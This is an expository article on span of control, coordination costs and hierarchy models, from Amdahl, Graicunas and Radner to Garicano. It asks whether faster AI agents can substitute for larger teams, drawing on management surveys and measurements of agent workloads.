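# Team size, span of control and working speed: whether faster workers can replace more workers

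## Span of control, coordination cost and working speed

Span of control is the number of people, or of artificial workers, who report directly to one manager. The term comes from the study of management, which has long asked how large a team can grow before its members spend too much of their effort coordinating with one another. Coordination cost is the time and money spent on dividing the job, passing information around and joining the results, rather than on the job itself. A firm with human staff can do little to reduce this cost, because a bigger job with the same deadline needs more people. A firm with software workers can instead give the job to a few workers running at high speed, who have less to coordinate than many workers at normal speed.

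Most of the software workers discussed here are agents, which are language models that work in steps, use tools such as web search or a compiler, and react to the results. Some of the literature deals with emulations, hypothetical software copies of human brains, which the economist Robin Hanson imagines running at many different speeds. For both, running speed k is how many times faster the software thinks than a reference worker. A worker with k = 10 does ten hours of thinking in one hour of wall-clock time, meaning time in the outside world.

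### Why people have one speed and software has many

A person can work longer hours but can't think much faster. A week has 168 hours, so even someone who never slept could work only about four times the usual 40. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) collects measurements of speech and reading in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Speech carries about 39 bits a second across 17 languages, whether they are spoken quickly or slowly, because the faster languages carry less information per syllable. Reading runs at 28 to 45 bits a second, and people who read faster than that understand less.

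Zheng and Meister's survey, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, gives a lower figure for whole tasks, about 10 bits a second, and finds much the same rate in typing, movement, perception and memory. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), their measure counts only information that changes the outcome of the task. For typing, it depends on the number of characters per second and how unpredictable each character is. Researchers dispute the figure of 10, but the exact number matters less than the narrow range. The top of the reading range is only 1.6 times the bottom.

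A language model has no such natural pace. It produces text in tokens, units of about a word or less, and its operator can raise the number of tokens per second without changing the model. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to do this: better hardware, speculative decoding (a cheap process drafts several tokens ahead and the model checks them together) and disaggregated serving (separate machines read the prompt and write the answer). Unlike an employer of people, an operator can therefore buy extra speed.

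### Levels and managers

If each manager has a span of s, N workers need N/s first-line managers. Those managers need N/s² managers of their own, and so on up to a single person at the top. The sum N/s + N/s² + N/s³ + … is about N/(s−1). With 10,000 workers and a span of 10, that makes 1,000 + 100 + 10 + 1 = 1,111 managers on four levels. With a span of 5, the same workforce needs about 2,500 managers on six levels.

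Gary Hamel, a professor at London Business School, does this calculation for a firm ten times as large in O'Reilly's *Escaping the Management Tax*. His 100,000 workers need 11,111 managers, whom *Down with bosses*, in Maclean's, divides into 10,000 who manage workers and 1,111 who manage other managers. Hamel correctly concludes that the expense of management rises with size in relative as well as absolute terms, but the relative rise in the number of managers is small. A firm of ten workers and one boss has 10 managers per 100 workers, and no firm with the same span exceeds about 11.1. Pay makes a larger difference. If managers earn three times as much as workers, Hamel's 11,111 managers cost a third as much as the 100,000 workers.

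If the firm replaces its 10,000 workers with 1,000 who run ten times faster, it needs 111 managers on three levels at a span of 10, which is a thousand fewer managers and one fewer level. The ratio of managers to workers hardly changes. But each subordinate now produces ten times as much in a day, so a manager who keeps a span of 10 and still thinks at ordinary speed would have ten times as much to read. This is one reason Hanson's bosses run fast too.

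### Pairs

Team members communicate with one another as well as with their manager. Each of n members can pair with n−1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is n(n−1)/2. Ten people form 45 pairs, twenty form 190 and a hundred form 4,950.

The number of possible pairs in a team, n(n−1)/2, is an upper limit on two-person channels, though writers on management and software often treat it as the amount of communication. Frederick Brooks, who managed large software projects, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that effort grows with n(n−1)/2 if each part of a task "must be separately coordinated with each other part". Few jobs meet that condition, and a hierarchy exists largely to avoid it. The firm with 10,000 workers and 1,111 managers has nearly 62 million possible pairs but only 11,110 reporting lines, one for everybody except the person at the top.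 *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast for teams of agents, where the number of channels grows with the square of team size in the worst case but in proportion to team size with one coordinator in the middle. The number of channels also doesn't measure how much passes through each one, since one pair may exchange a message a year and another a hundred a day.

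### The limit on headcount

Even a team that spent no time coordinating would be limited by work that has to happen in order. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, used this point to argue against machines with many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed went on housekeeping, the management of data, and that this work appeared to be sequential. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. He therefore estimated that a machine could run at most five to seven times as fast as a single processor, however many others shared the remaining work. He concluded that effort on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential speed rises by very nearly as much as parallel speed.

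Amdahl also compared buying a larger single machine with adding a second processor. By the price statistics of his day, twice the hardware in a single machine gave four times the performance. Two processors with a shared memory took 2.2 times the hardware, including 0.2 for the switches between them, and gave 1.8 times the performance. Those ratios apply to the computers of the 1960s, but a firm of agents faces the same comparison.

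His paper argues in words. The formula that now bears his name takes a few lines to derive. Let one worker finish a job in one unit of time, and let p be the parallelisable share, the part that several workers can do at once. The remaining 1−p takes as long as ever. The parallelisable part takes p/n when n workers split it evenly. The team therefore needs (1−p) + p/n, and it is faster than the single worker by a factor of

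1 / ((1−p) + p/n).

If 90% of the work can be divided among workers (p = 0.9), ten workers finish in 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the time one worker needs, which is 5.3 times as fast. A hundred workers are 9.2 times as fast. Adding more workers can never make the work more than 10 times as fast, because the remaining tenth must be done in sequence. At p = 0.5, the limit is 2 times.

Amdahl's law leaves out coordination cost, so real teams should do worse than it predicts. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) accounts for this by multiplying n by an efficiency E between 0 and 1. One reason it gives for expecting E to be below 1 in teams of agents is that they coordinate in ordinary language, which is vaguer than the protocols processors use. If E is 0.5, ten workers count as five and their gain drops from 5.3 to 3.6. A constant E doesn't change the ceiling of 10, but the team needs more members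 to get near it. If E falls quickly enough as the team grows, an extra member slows the job down.

### The limit on speed

A fast worker escapes the trouble with sequential work, because running faster shortens every step of the worker's own thinking, in whatever order the steps come. What it cannot shorten is waiting for something outside: a test run, a website, a colleague's reply. Let w be the share of the time that a worker at normal speed spends waiting. At k times the speed the waiting still takes w and everything else takes (1−w)/k, so the gain is

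1 / (w + (1−w)/k).

With w = 0.4, a worker who is ten times as fast gets 2.2 times as much done, and no increase in speed can raise this above 2.5 times. This is Amdahl's formula with different letters. The encyclopedia article *Amdahl's law* gives the general rule behind it, that improving one part of a system helps only in proportion to the time that part is in use.

| Factor | Gain from that many workers (p = 0.9) | Gain from one worker at that speed (w = 0.4) |
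|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 |

The two formulas have the same form, so ten times the speed beats ten times the headcount whenever w is smaller than 1−p, that is, whenever the job involves less waiting than sequential work. The ranking in the table reverses for a job with p = 0.5 and w = 0.1, which ten workers finish 1.8 times as fast and one worker at ten times the speed finishes 5.3 times as fast.

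For today's agents, w depends heavily on the task. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that the language model runs for 71 to 98% of total time, which leaves at most 29% for tools and puts the ceiling on speedup at 3.4 or higher. Bai and colleagues measured 16 to 37% for tools and cite an earlier report of 35 to 61%. Tools take a larger share in everyday programming. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Tools took 59.8% of the time between a request and its answer, which would cap the speedup from a faster model at about 1.7. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of tool calls but took 85% of the tool time.

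Tool time somewhat overstates w, because some of the slow calls that Zhu and colleagues logged hand work to another agent, which a faster model would also speed up. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) found tool shares of 54 to 73% in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, but their agents had to run specialist scientific models on a graphics processor, which better hardware could speed up.

Workers also spend a larger share of their time waiting as they speed up. A worker who waits 40% of the time at normal speed waits 87% of the time at ten times the speed. Bai and colleagues expect this of agents in general, and measurements by Wiedmann and colleagues are consistent with it. Among three models of one family, tools took 55% of the time with the slowest model (70 tokens a second) and 70% with the fastest (127 tokens a second). The fastest completed only 7.2 steps a minute, compared with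 6.1 for the slowest, partly because it took more and shorter steps. It was also the smallest of the three, so speed was not the only difference.

A fast worker can sometimes do something else while it waits, but Bai and colleagues report that in two common benchmarks only 15 to 25% of tool calls could run alongside the call before them. Their system, SPORK, has the model guess its next tool call early, so that the tool can start while the model is still reasoning. On a set of questions that require web searches, this cut the 95th-percentile completion time from 131.9 to 108.1 seconds. Techniques like this lower w but do not change k.

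Waiting for people can outweigh all of this. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the agent spent 92.3% of the time waiting for its user. Many users had left a session open for hours or days, but the share was still 64.3% when every gap was capped at one hour. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats human thinking as the sequential part in Amdahl's law, the part that can't be divided among agents. A single agent also has to wait for that thinking, however fast it works. A job that repeatedly needs a person's decisions therefore gains little from more agents or faster ones.

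### What counts as a substitute

Speed substitutes for headcount only when a smaller team delivers the same output by the same date. If the output can grow, Gustafson's law (1988) applies instead of Amdahl's ceiling. By that law, a job on which ten workers spend a tenth of their time in sequence and the rest in parallel would take one worker 0.1 + 9 = 9.1 times as long. *The Novelty Bottleneck* recommends using agents this way, to get through more routine problems in the same time.

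If the deadline can slip, a manager can use a smaller team without faster workers. Brooks held that sequential constraints set the number of months a project needs, and that the number of independent subtasks sets the most people it can use. He concluded that a manager can plan for fewer people and more months, at the risk that the product is obsolete when it arrives, but not for more people and fewer months. If its members work faster, a small team can fit those extra months of thinking into the original schedule, to the extent that time spent waiting allows.

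*AIRA_2* (2026) describes a system of agents for AI research that faces a similar trade-off. A fixed budget of processors can run more subagents for less time, or fewer for longer. The paper's model of performance is based on the product of the logarithms of the number of subagents and the time, so each extra unit of either adds less than the last. The developers chose that form because they wanted diminishing returns, so the diminishing returns are partly an assumption.

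Together, the two formulas give the number of fast workers a job needs. Ten ordinary workers with p = 0.9 finish in 0.19 units of time. If the job involves no waiting, one worker at 5.3 times the speed matches them. If waiting takes 40% of the time in every part of the job, no single worker can match them, because working faster can speed up the job by at most 2.5 times. With the same waiting, three workers at ten times the speed finish in 0.18 units and can replace the ten, which reduces the possible pairs from 45 to three. This calculation ignores coordination. If coordination halves what each of the ten contributes, they need 0.28 units, while two of the fast workers with no coordination loss finish in 0.25.

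## Graicunas's count of relationships and the spans managers have

The pair count n(n−1)/2 covers everyone on a team but doesn't show the manager's load separately. V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant, tried to count that load in "Relationship in Organization", a short 1933 paper that Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937) reprinted in *Papers on the Science of Administration*.

### Single, cross and group relationships

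Graicunas starts with a supervisor, Tom, who has two subordinates, Dick and Harry. Tom has a direct single relationship with each of them. He can also speak to them together, and each behaves differently when the other is in the room, so Graicunas counts two direct group relationships. He also counts two cross relationships, what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick, because Tom must consider both when he gives the pair work to do in his absence. Two subordinates therefore make six relationships in total.

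With n subordinates there are n single relationships and n(n−1) cross relationships, since each pair counts once in each direction. For the group relationships, consider one subordinate. The other n−1 can form 2^(n−1) combinations, counting the empty one, so this subordinate can face Tom in 2^(n−1) − 1 different companies. For all n subordinates that makes n(2^(n−1) − 1). The three terms add up to

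n(2^(n−1) + n − 1).

Graicunas also gave a minimum count, which includes each pair and each group only once and comes to 2^n − 1 + n(n−1)/2.

| Subordinates | Single | Cross | Group | Total | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 | 41 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 | 78 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 1,016 | 1,080 | 283 |
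| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 | 4,161 |

On either count, each new subordinate roughly doubles the total once the team has four or five members. The fifth adds 56 relationships, 20 for the newcomer and nine for each of the four colleagues. Graicunas compared this 127% rise in complexity with a 20% gain in working capacity, though adding a fifth person to a team of four is a 25% gain.

### The limit of five or six

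To turn his count into a limit on subordinates, Graicunas needed to know how many relationships a manager can handle. He cited the psychologists' "span of attention", by which most people can repeat no more than six digits after hearing them once. Taken literally, that would limit a manager to two subordinates, who already create six relationships. He instead assumed that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross and 28 group relationships, and concluded that nobody should have more than five subordinates and "most probably, only four". But 12 and 28 are the entries in his table for four subordinates, so his assumption already contained the limit. He had no measurements of managers to support it.

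He also used leaders' experience as evidence. Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general, held that the average person can effectively manage three to six others, with groups of three near the top of an organisation and six near the bottom. A president of General Electric thought the eight or nine people reporting to him were too many and was reorganising to reduce the number to four or five.

Lyndall Urwick, who co-edited the 1937 collection, turned the argument into a rule that no superior can directly supervise more than five or at most six subordinates "whose work interlocks" (quoted in Rogers, 1972, *Span of Control*, a review written at the US Army War College). Rogers wrongly states that Graicunas recommended no number. Urwick's figure is a slightly looser version of Graicunas's, and the formula doesn't single it out either. Under the formula, six subordinates create five times as many relationships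 as four.

The condition about interlocking work also came from Graicunas, who exempted routine jobs and independent jobs from the rule. A British divisional commander in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led identical infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with each other. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974) exempts the lowest level of supervision, since a foreman can control repetitive work from each worker's output figures. With these exceptions, the rule applies mostly to senior managers.

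### Possible relationships and relationships that take time

Rogers objects that Graicunas ignored how often each relationship arises and how much it matters. Rogers cites a 1951 survey in which the American Management Association asked 141 companies how many executives reported to the president. Among the 100 companies with more than 5,000 employees, 74 presidents had more than six direct reports, and ten had exactly 12. By Graicunas's formula, each of those ten had 24,708 relationships to manage. Spending one minute a week on each would take 412 hours, and a week has only 168. Evidently most of the possible groupings never meet, or never need the president's attention.

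The median span for all 141 companies was between eight and nine. Ernest Dale, who ran the survey, nevertheless advised that no superior should have more than six immediate subordinates with interrelated work. Large companies did not follow this rule, but the survey doesn't refute it, because it doesn't show whether presidents with wide spans managed well.

Herbert Simon, then a political scientist in Illinois, objected on different grounds in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), pointing out that narrow spans add levels to the hierarchy. When two people in different branches need a decision, the matter has to go up to their nearest common superior and come back down as orders. Each added level can make that route longer.

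Simon illustrated the conflict with two proposals for one small health department. The first describes a department in which all eleven employees report to the health officer, who has to attend personally to details such as clinic treatments. It recommends adding a chief inspector and a head nurse to relieve him. The second starts from that new structure and attributes red tape and needless review to it. It recommends abolishing both posts, returning their holders to inspecting and nursing, and having nine people report to the health officer. Both proposals sound reasonable, and Simon argued that a principle of small spans can't decide between them. He also noted that supporters of the principle had proposed spans of three, five and even eleven without explaining how they reached these numbers.

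### What spans depend on

Later researchers mostly studied which conditions go with wide and narrow spans. Guadalupe, Li and Wulf (2012), in *Who Lives in the C-Suite?*, used data on about 300 large US firms from 1986 onwards. They found that the average number of managers reporting to the chief executive rose from about five to about ten by the mid-2000s. The later figure is less certain because it comes from the organisation charts of only 43 firms, but the trend looks similar within those 43 firms alone.

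Chief executives' spans doubled, and about three-quarters of the growth came from functional managers, who run one activity such as finance or marketing for the whole company. Their number rose from 3.1 to 6.7 per chief executive, while the number of general managers, who each run a business unit, rose by only 1.3. This fits poorly with Graicunas's expectation that his principle would matter more as firms organised themselves by function, because specialists have to coordinate with everybody.

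One explanation is that a new subordinate can take over coordination as well as create it. Graicunas's formula has no term for this reduction in the manager's load. When Lou Gerstner took charge of IBM in 1993, its business units were running 100 marketing campaigns through various advertising agencies. He appointed a chief marketing officer, who gave all the work to one agency. By 1994 Gerstner had 14 direct reports, nine of them functional managers.

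Technology also affects spans, and the effect depends on the kind of technology. *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, by Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, covers firms in the United States and seven European countries. Systems that give people information for their work, such as computer-aided design, were associated with more autonomy and wider spans. Data networks, which make communication easier, were associated with less autonomy for both workers and plant managers. The results held when the researchers used differences in telecommunication costs caused by national regulation, which makes it less likely that some other feature of the firms explains them. Better communication may therefore not reduce a manager's load, since subordinates who can easily pass questions upwards may settle fewer of them alone.

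The manager's ability also matters. In economic theory, an able manager should have a wide span because good decisions are worth more when they affect more people. Smeets, Waldman and Warzynski (2019), in *Performance, Career Dynamics, and Span of Control*, found support for this in the reporting lines of a single firm, whose beliefs about each manager's ability changed over the manager's career. Temperament may have a separate influence. Rogers recounts that Sears, Roebuck, the American retailer, hoped to spread wide spans by moving store managers who delegated freely into stores with many intermediate supervisors, and those who kept close control into stores without them. The first group removed the supervisors, as planned, but the second group appointed some.

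Spans also vary with level. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* models the choice of span as a balance between saving time and saving wages, and derives spans that widen towards the bottom, as Hamilton had advised. If only time matters, the best span is the same at every level. Studies of real organisations roughly fit this pattern, with spans that widen downwards in businesses but are more uniform in armies, where cost matters less than time.

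### Spans in 2025 and 2026

Harter's *Span of Control* reports that the polling company Gallup found an average of 12.1 direct reports per American manager in 2025, about twice the classical limit. The average was up from 10.9 in 2024 and was nearly 50% higher than in 2013. The median has stayed at five or six. Two-thirds of managers have fewer than ten direct reports, 22% have 10 to 24, and 13% have 25 or more. Harter attributes most of the latest increase in the average to a two-percentage-point rise in the share of teams with 25 or more members.

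The typical manager therefore still has a team small enough for Urwick to have accepted, but the typical employee works in a larger one. For every 100 managers there are about 1,210 direct reports, and the 13 managers with the largest teams must have at least 325 of them, more than a quarter.

Some technology companies have much wider spans. *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Meta's applied AI engineering division has 50 employees for each manager. Lichtenberg sees AI as both a cause of wider spans and a justification for them. HR Brew's *Middle managers are feeling the pressure of flattened corporate structures* (2026) names Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the companies that have cut middle management. Lichtenberg also reports that spans have nearly doubled since 2013, but Gallup's averages show a smaller change and don't test his explanation.

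*Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) provides better evidence on AI. It estimates the number of levels in 3,128 US public firms from 2016 to 2023, using the online résumés of about seven million employees. The ranking of jobs was inferred from the moves people made between them. The average firm had nearly ten levels. That average fell over the period, but only 18% of firms changed their number of levels, and three-quarters of the changes were increases, so much of the decline may reflect which firms were public in each year. Firms that adopted AI reduced their levels afterwards. However, levels are only an indirect guide to spans, because a firm that shrinks can lose a level without giving any manager more subordinates.

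Ewens and Giroud's results are also relevant to Simon's dilemma. Firms with more levels had higher overheads and lower revenue per employee, yet they were more profitable. This is a correlation, but it does not support the idea that flatter firms are always better.

### Engagement and workload

Surveys link very wide spans to somewhat worse management, with no sudden drop at five or six direct reports. Pernicek's *Span of Control*, an analysis by the employee-survey company Quantum Workplace, puts employees' favourable ratings of their managers' effectiveness at around 70% for managers with up to eight direct reports, about two points lower for those with nine to sixteen, and about 63% for those with 65 or more. On Graicunas's count, the number of relationships rises from 1,080 with eight direct reports to more than 10²¹ with 65.

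Pernicek recommends a span of eight or nine direct reports, the range in which managers themselves were most engaged in a sample of more than 20,000 managers at 169 organisations. Managers with one or two direct reports were the least engaged. Pernicek says the differences are not huge, so "eight to nine" is better treated as a rule of thumb than as a measured optimum. These comparisons may understate the harm of a wide span, because firms tend to give large teams to their better managers, or to managers whose staff need little help.

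In Gallup's surveys, the effect of a large team depends on what else the manager has to do. Nearly all managers do some work of their own besides managing, and it takes up a median of 40% of their time. Harter reports that managers who spend less time than that on their own work stay more engaged than average, whatever the size of their team. Those who spend more are less engaged, and the gap widens as the team grows. Managers who work from home or in a hybrid arrangement also tend to be less engaged when their teams are larger, but team size makes little difference for those on site.

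Employees' engagement depends more on feedback than on team size. Across seven Gallup studies with 44,025 responses, about 70% of employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were engaged, compared with about 25% of the rest, and this held in small and large teams alike. The same people reported both the feedback and their engagement, so a generally contented employee may score high on both. Gallup also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells tools for selecting and developing managers. Even so, the result suggests that a manager with a large team still has to spend time with each person.

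There is less direct evidence on managers' workload. Lichtenberg cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 75% of human-resources leaders believed that managers were overwhelmed by their growing responsibilities, but this figure reflects the leaders' opinions, not managers' measured hours. Gallup puts manager engagement worldwide at 22% in 2025, down nine points from 2022, but does not link the fall to team size.

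### How the load grows

None of these studies timed managers with different spans, so we can only infer how a manager's load grows with the span. Part of it must be proportional to the number of subordinates. Harter suggests 15 to 30 minutes of feedback a week for each person, which is three to six hours for a team of 12 and 12.5 to 25 hours for a team of 50. A manager who spends 40% of a 40-hour week on other work has 24 hours left, and at Meta's ratio feedback alone could take all of them.

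The rest of the load comes from subordinates whose work interlocks, and here Graicunas was right that it can grow faster than the team. But it depends on the pairs and groups that actually need the manager. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each subordinate takes two hours of the manager's week, that each pair whose work collides takes another half hour, and that larger groups take no extra time. If q is the share of pairs that collide, the weekly load in hours is

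2n + 0.5q × n(n−1)/2.

A manager with 40 hours for the job could supervise 20 people if no pairs collide, 14 if a fifth of them do, and nine if all of them do. Even in the worst case, the load grows with the square of the team's size rather than doubling with each new member. The surveys fit this slower growth much better than Graicunas's formula, though they can't establish the exact curve. Halving the time each subordinate needs would raise the limit from 20 to 40 if no pairs collide, but only from nine to 11 if all of them do, because most of the manager's time would then go on collisions.

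## Clerks who add numbers and experts who answer questions: two models of a hierarchy

A firm with narrow spans needs more levels of management, and information has to pass through each one. Several economists have modelled the effects. Roy Radner treated managers as clerks who add up figures and worked out how soon the total can reach the top. Luis Garicano treated them as experts who answer questions their subordinates can't, and his model shows how many subordinates one expert can serve. Oliver Williamson's older model is about how much of a message is preserved as it passes from one level to the next.

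### Control lost between levels

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, wanted to explain why a firm can't keep growing by adding levels. He defined control as the fraction α of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. A firm with n levels has n−1 steps between them, so the bottom level carries out α^(n−1) of what the top intends. If α = 0.9, the workers in a firm with two levels, a boss and some workers, carry out 90% of what the boss intends. In a firm with four levels, they carry out 0.9³, or 73%.

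Williamson's evidence came from Frederic Bartlett's psychology experiments, not from firms. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) describes these experiments at length. Bartlett had people pass a story or a drawing along a chain, each working only from the previous person's version. After eighteen people had redrawn an owl, it was recognisably a cat. Employees can do better, because they can ask what the boss meant and the boss can visit the shop floor, but Williamson assumed that nothing corrects the errors along the way.

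The loss limits the firm's size because each new level multiplies the number of workers by the span but reduces what each worker usefully produces. Suppose the span is 10, α is 0.9 and pay doubles with each level, so that managers add about a quarter to the wage bill. Suppose also that a perfectly controlled worker would bring in twice a worker's wage after non-wage costs. By Williamson's formula, a firm with 1,000 workers makes a profit of about 210 workers' wages, one with 10,000 makes about 620, and one with 100,000 loses about 6,900.

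Faster workers can let the firm remove a level of management. If managers keep pace, 1,000 workers at ten times the speed do the work of 10,000, and the firm preserves 73% of the boss's intentions instead of 66%. If speed costs no more per unit of work, profit rises from about 620 to about 2,100. All of this gain comes from removing the level. Replacing 10,000 workers with 5,000 at double speed would leave the number of levels unchanged, so the share of intentions preserved, α^(n−1), would stay the same.

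Narrower spans might raise α, since each manager has more time for each subordinate. But with 10,000 workers, a span of 5 means six steps from top to bottom instead of four. Control over the whole firm improves only if α rises from 0.9 to more than 0.932.

In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) replied that the limit depends on how managers supervise. If employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them, they have reason to work all the time, and the height of the hierarchy doesn't limit the firm's size. If they can tell, they may work only while someone is watching, and the height may limit the firm's size. Calvo and Wellisz also found a reason to pay higher levels more even when all employees are essentially identical, whereas Williamson assumed that pay rises with rank.

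Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think this result needs daring extra assumptions, and they cite a mathematical refutation by Camacho and White (1981). However, the two sides are partly considering different losses. Unannounced checks can stop people from slacking, but they don't help a willing employee who has misunderstood an instruction. A firm that logs everything its software workers do can easily make unannounced checks, because it can decide afterwards which records to inspect, but it still has to give clear instructions.

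In van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's simulation, a superior and a perfectly honest subordinate exchange orders and reports, each slightly garbled. A badly informed superior asks worse questions and so becomes even less informed. Control collapsed suddenly and permanently in eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods, and in the other two when the runs continued. They conclude that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. However, no collapse occurred in an earlier version, in which the quality of the answers was proportional to the quality of the questions. Control collapsed only after they made answer quality proportional to question quality raised to the power of 1.2, so the conclusion depends heavily on an assumed number. If they are right, a firm that makes decisions ten times as fast would lose control in a tenth of the time.

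### How quickly clerks can add

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, judged an organisation by the number of people who process its information and the delay before it can act on the result. Suppose a head office has to total N sales figures, and a clerk can add one figure to a running total in each step. A single clerk needs N steps. If P clerks share the figures equally, each has a subtotal after N/P steps. Half the clerks then hand their subtotals to the other half, who each add one to their own in a single step. The clerks who still hold subtotals pair off again, and so on until one clerk has the grand total.

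When P is a power of two, the merging takes log₂P rounds, the number of times P can be halved before it reaches 1. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, give the delay of Radner's fastest arrangement as

N/P + log₂P.

For 1,024 figures, 32 clerks need 32 steps for their subtotals and five for merging, or 37 in total.

| Clerks | Steps until the total is ready | Speed a single clerk would need | Steps of work by all clerks together |
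|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 131 | 7.8 | 1,031 |
| 32 | 37 | 27.7 | 1,055 |
| 128 | 15 | 68.3 | 1,151 |
| 512 | 11 | 93.1 | 1,535 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 93.1 | 2,047 |

Adding 1,024 figures takes at least 11 steps, however many clerks there are. In the first step, each clerk can only pick up a figure, which leaves 1,024 numbers. In every later step, each clerk can combine two numbers into one, so the count can at best halve, and it takes ten halvings to get from 1,024 to one.

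Only faster clerks can get below this minimum time, because they merge faster as well as add faster. A single clerk about 28 times as fast as an ordinary one matches the team of 32, and one 94 times as fast beats a team of ordinary clerks of any size. In Amdahl's law the sequential part stays fixed as workers join, but here the merging grows with the team.

Replacing a small team with one fast clerk saves little capacity. Thirty-two clerks finish only slightly later than they would if merging took no time, so replacing them saves about an eighth of their combined capacity. Replacing 512 clerks with one who is 93 times as fast saves more than four-fifths. Much of that saving is time the 512 would spend idle, since most of them have nothing left to do after the first few steps. Some of it is the extra work created by dividing the job. Van Zandt (1994) points out in *Hierarchical computation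 of the resource allocation problem* that each message in Radner's model takes its reader an additional step, so dividing the job shortens the delay but increases the total work.

### A fast clerk at the top

Radner's fastest office has an irregular organisation chart. The top clerk in a team of 32 has five direct subordinates, one of whom collects the subtotals of half the office while another hands over only a personal subtotal. Conventional charts are slower. By Schulte and Grüner's formulas, 31 clerks in a pyramid where every manager has two subordinates need 72 steps, because the 15 managers wait while the 16 clerks at the bottom add up the raw figures. A boss with 32 direct subordinates gets the total after 64 steps and spends the last 32 adding their subtotals one at a time.

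Speeding up only the boss is enough to make the flat office fast. If the boss is ten times as fast as the subordinates, merging takes 3.2 steps instead of 32, and the total is ready after about 35, slightly sooner than with Radner's best arrangement of 32 ordinary clerks. Prat (1997), in *Hierarchies of processors with endogenous capacity*, reached a more general result for organisations that can buy processing capacity at a price that rises with the amount. Their efficient hierarchies tend to have equal capacity within each level and more at higher levels, and everyone reports to the level directly above. A regular hierarchy is therefore no longer a disadvantage when an organisation can choose its workers' speeds.

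### What a fast clerk can't replace

Radner's clerks never make mistakes. Schulte and Grüner modelled clerks who do, and gave them a different job, choosing the best of N alternatives by comparing them two at a time. Each clerk remembers only the alternative they judge better, which is sometimes the wrong one. The fastest hierarchy made better choices than both conventional ones, so an organisation choosing among these hierarchies does not have to trade quality for speed.

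Their formula is much less favourable to a single fast clerk. If one comparison in ten goes wrong, a single clerk finds the best of 1,024 alternatives less than 1% of the time. Thirty-two clerks find it 16% of the time, and 1,024 clerks 35%. With one clerk, the best alternative may have to survive hundreds of comparisons, compared with only ten in the largest team. Making the clerk faster doesn't change these odds. A clerk who could remember more than one alternative could run the largest team's knockout tournament alone and do just as well. A clerk with time to spare could also repeat doubtful comparisons.

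More clerks also help when work keeps arriving. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* distinguishes between hiring administrators to finish one task sooner and hiring them to handle a faster flow of tasks. The floor of 11 steps applies only to a single task. Ten teams of 32 clerks can total ten batches in 37 steps, and a hundred teams can total a hundred batches in the same time. The clerk who is 28 times as fast completes one batch in that time. A firm that cares about throughput rather than the time each batch takes can therefore add workers without running into Radner's limit.

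Delay makes decisions worse because the figures go out of date while clerks process them. Van Zandt modelled a firm that regularly divides a resource among its shops. With 1,024 shops, a single central office bases its decisions on figures 14 periods old. If the firm creates 32 divisions, each can divide its share using figures nine periods old, but the centre must then use figures 18 periods old, and the number of calculations rises from 3,073 to 3,201. As long as administrators cost money, the firm has a best size, which shrinks when conditions change more quickly. Faster administrators increase the best size because less changes while they work, but this effect disappears if customers and competitors speed up equally.

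Adding figures is also unusually easy to divide among workers. The sum of a thousand numbers takes no longer to read than a single number, and clerks can add them in any order. But a manager's summary of ten reports is either longer than each of them or leaves something out. Radner's model doesn't include this loss of information, which Williamson studied, so merging probably takes longer in real organisations than the model's log₂P term.

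### How many people an expert can help

Radner's clerks all know the same things. In Garicano's *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000), production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rarer or harder ones to specialists. Nobody has to learn everything, but the specialists spend time answering questions.

Let each worker meet one problem per unit of time and pass up a share u of them, and let each question take h units of the manager's time. A team of n workers then needs n × h × u of that time. A manager who does nothing else has one unit to give, so the largest span is

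1/(h × u).

If a question takes half a unit and workers pass up a fifth of their problems, the span is 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10. To include running speeds, let the manager work m times as fast as before and the workers k times as fast. Questions arrive k times as often and each takes 1/m as long to answer, which gives a span of

(m/k) × 1/(h × u).

So the span depends on the manager's speed relative to the workers' speed, and stays the same if both rise together.

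| Who runs twice as fast | Span | Problems the team solves per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 |
| Only the manager | 20 | 20 |
| Only the workers | 5 | 10 |
| Everyone | 10 | 20 |

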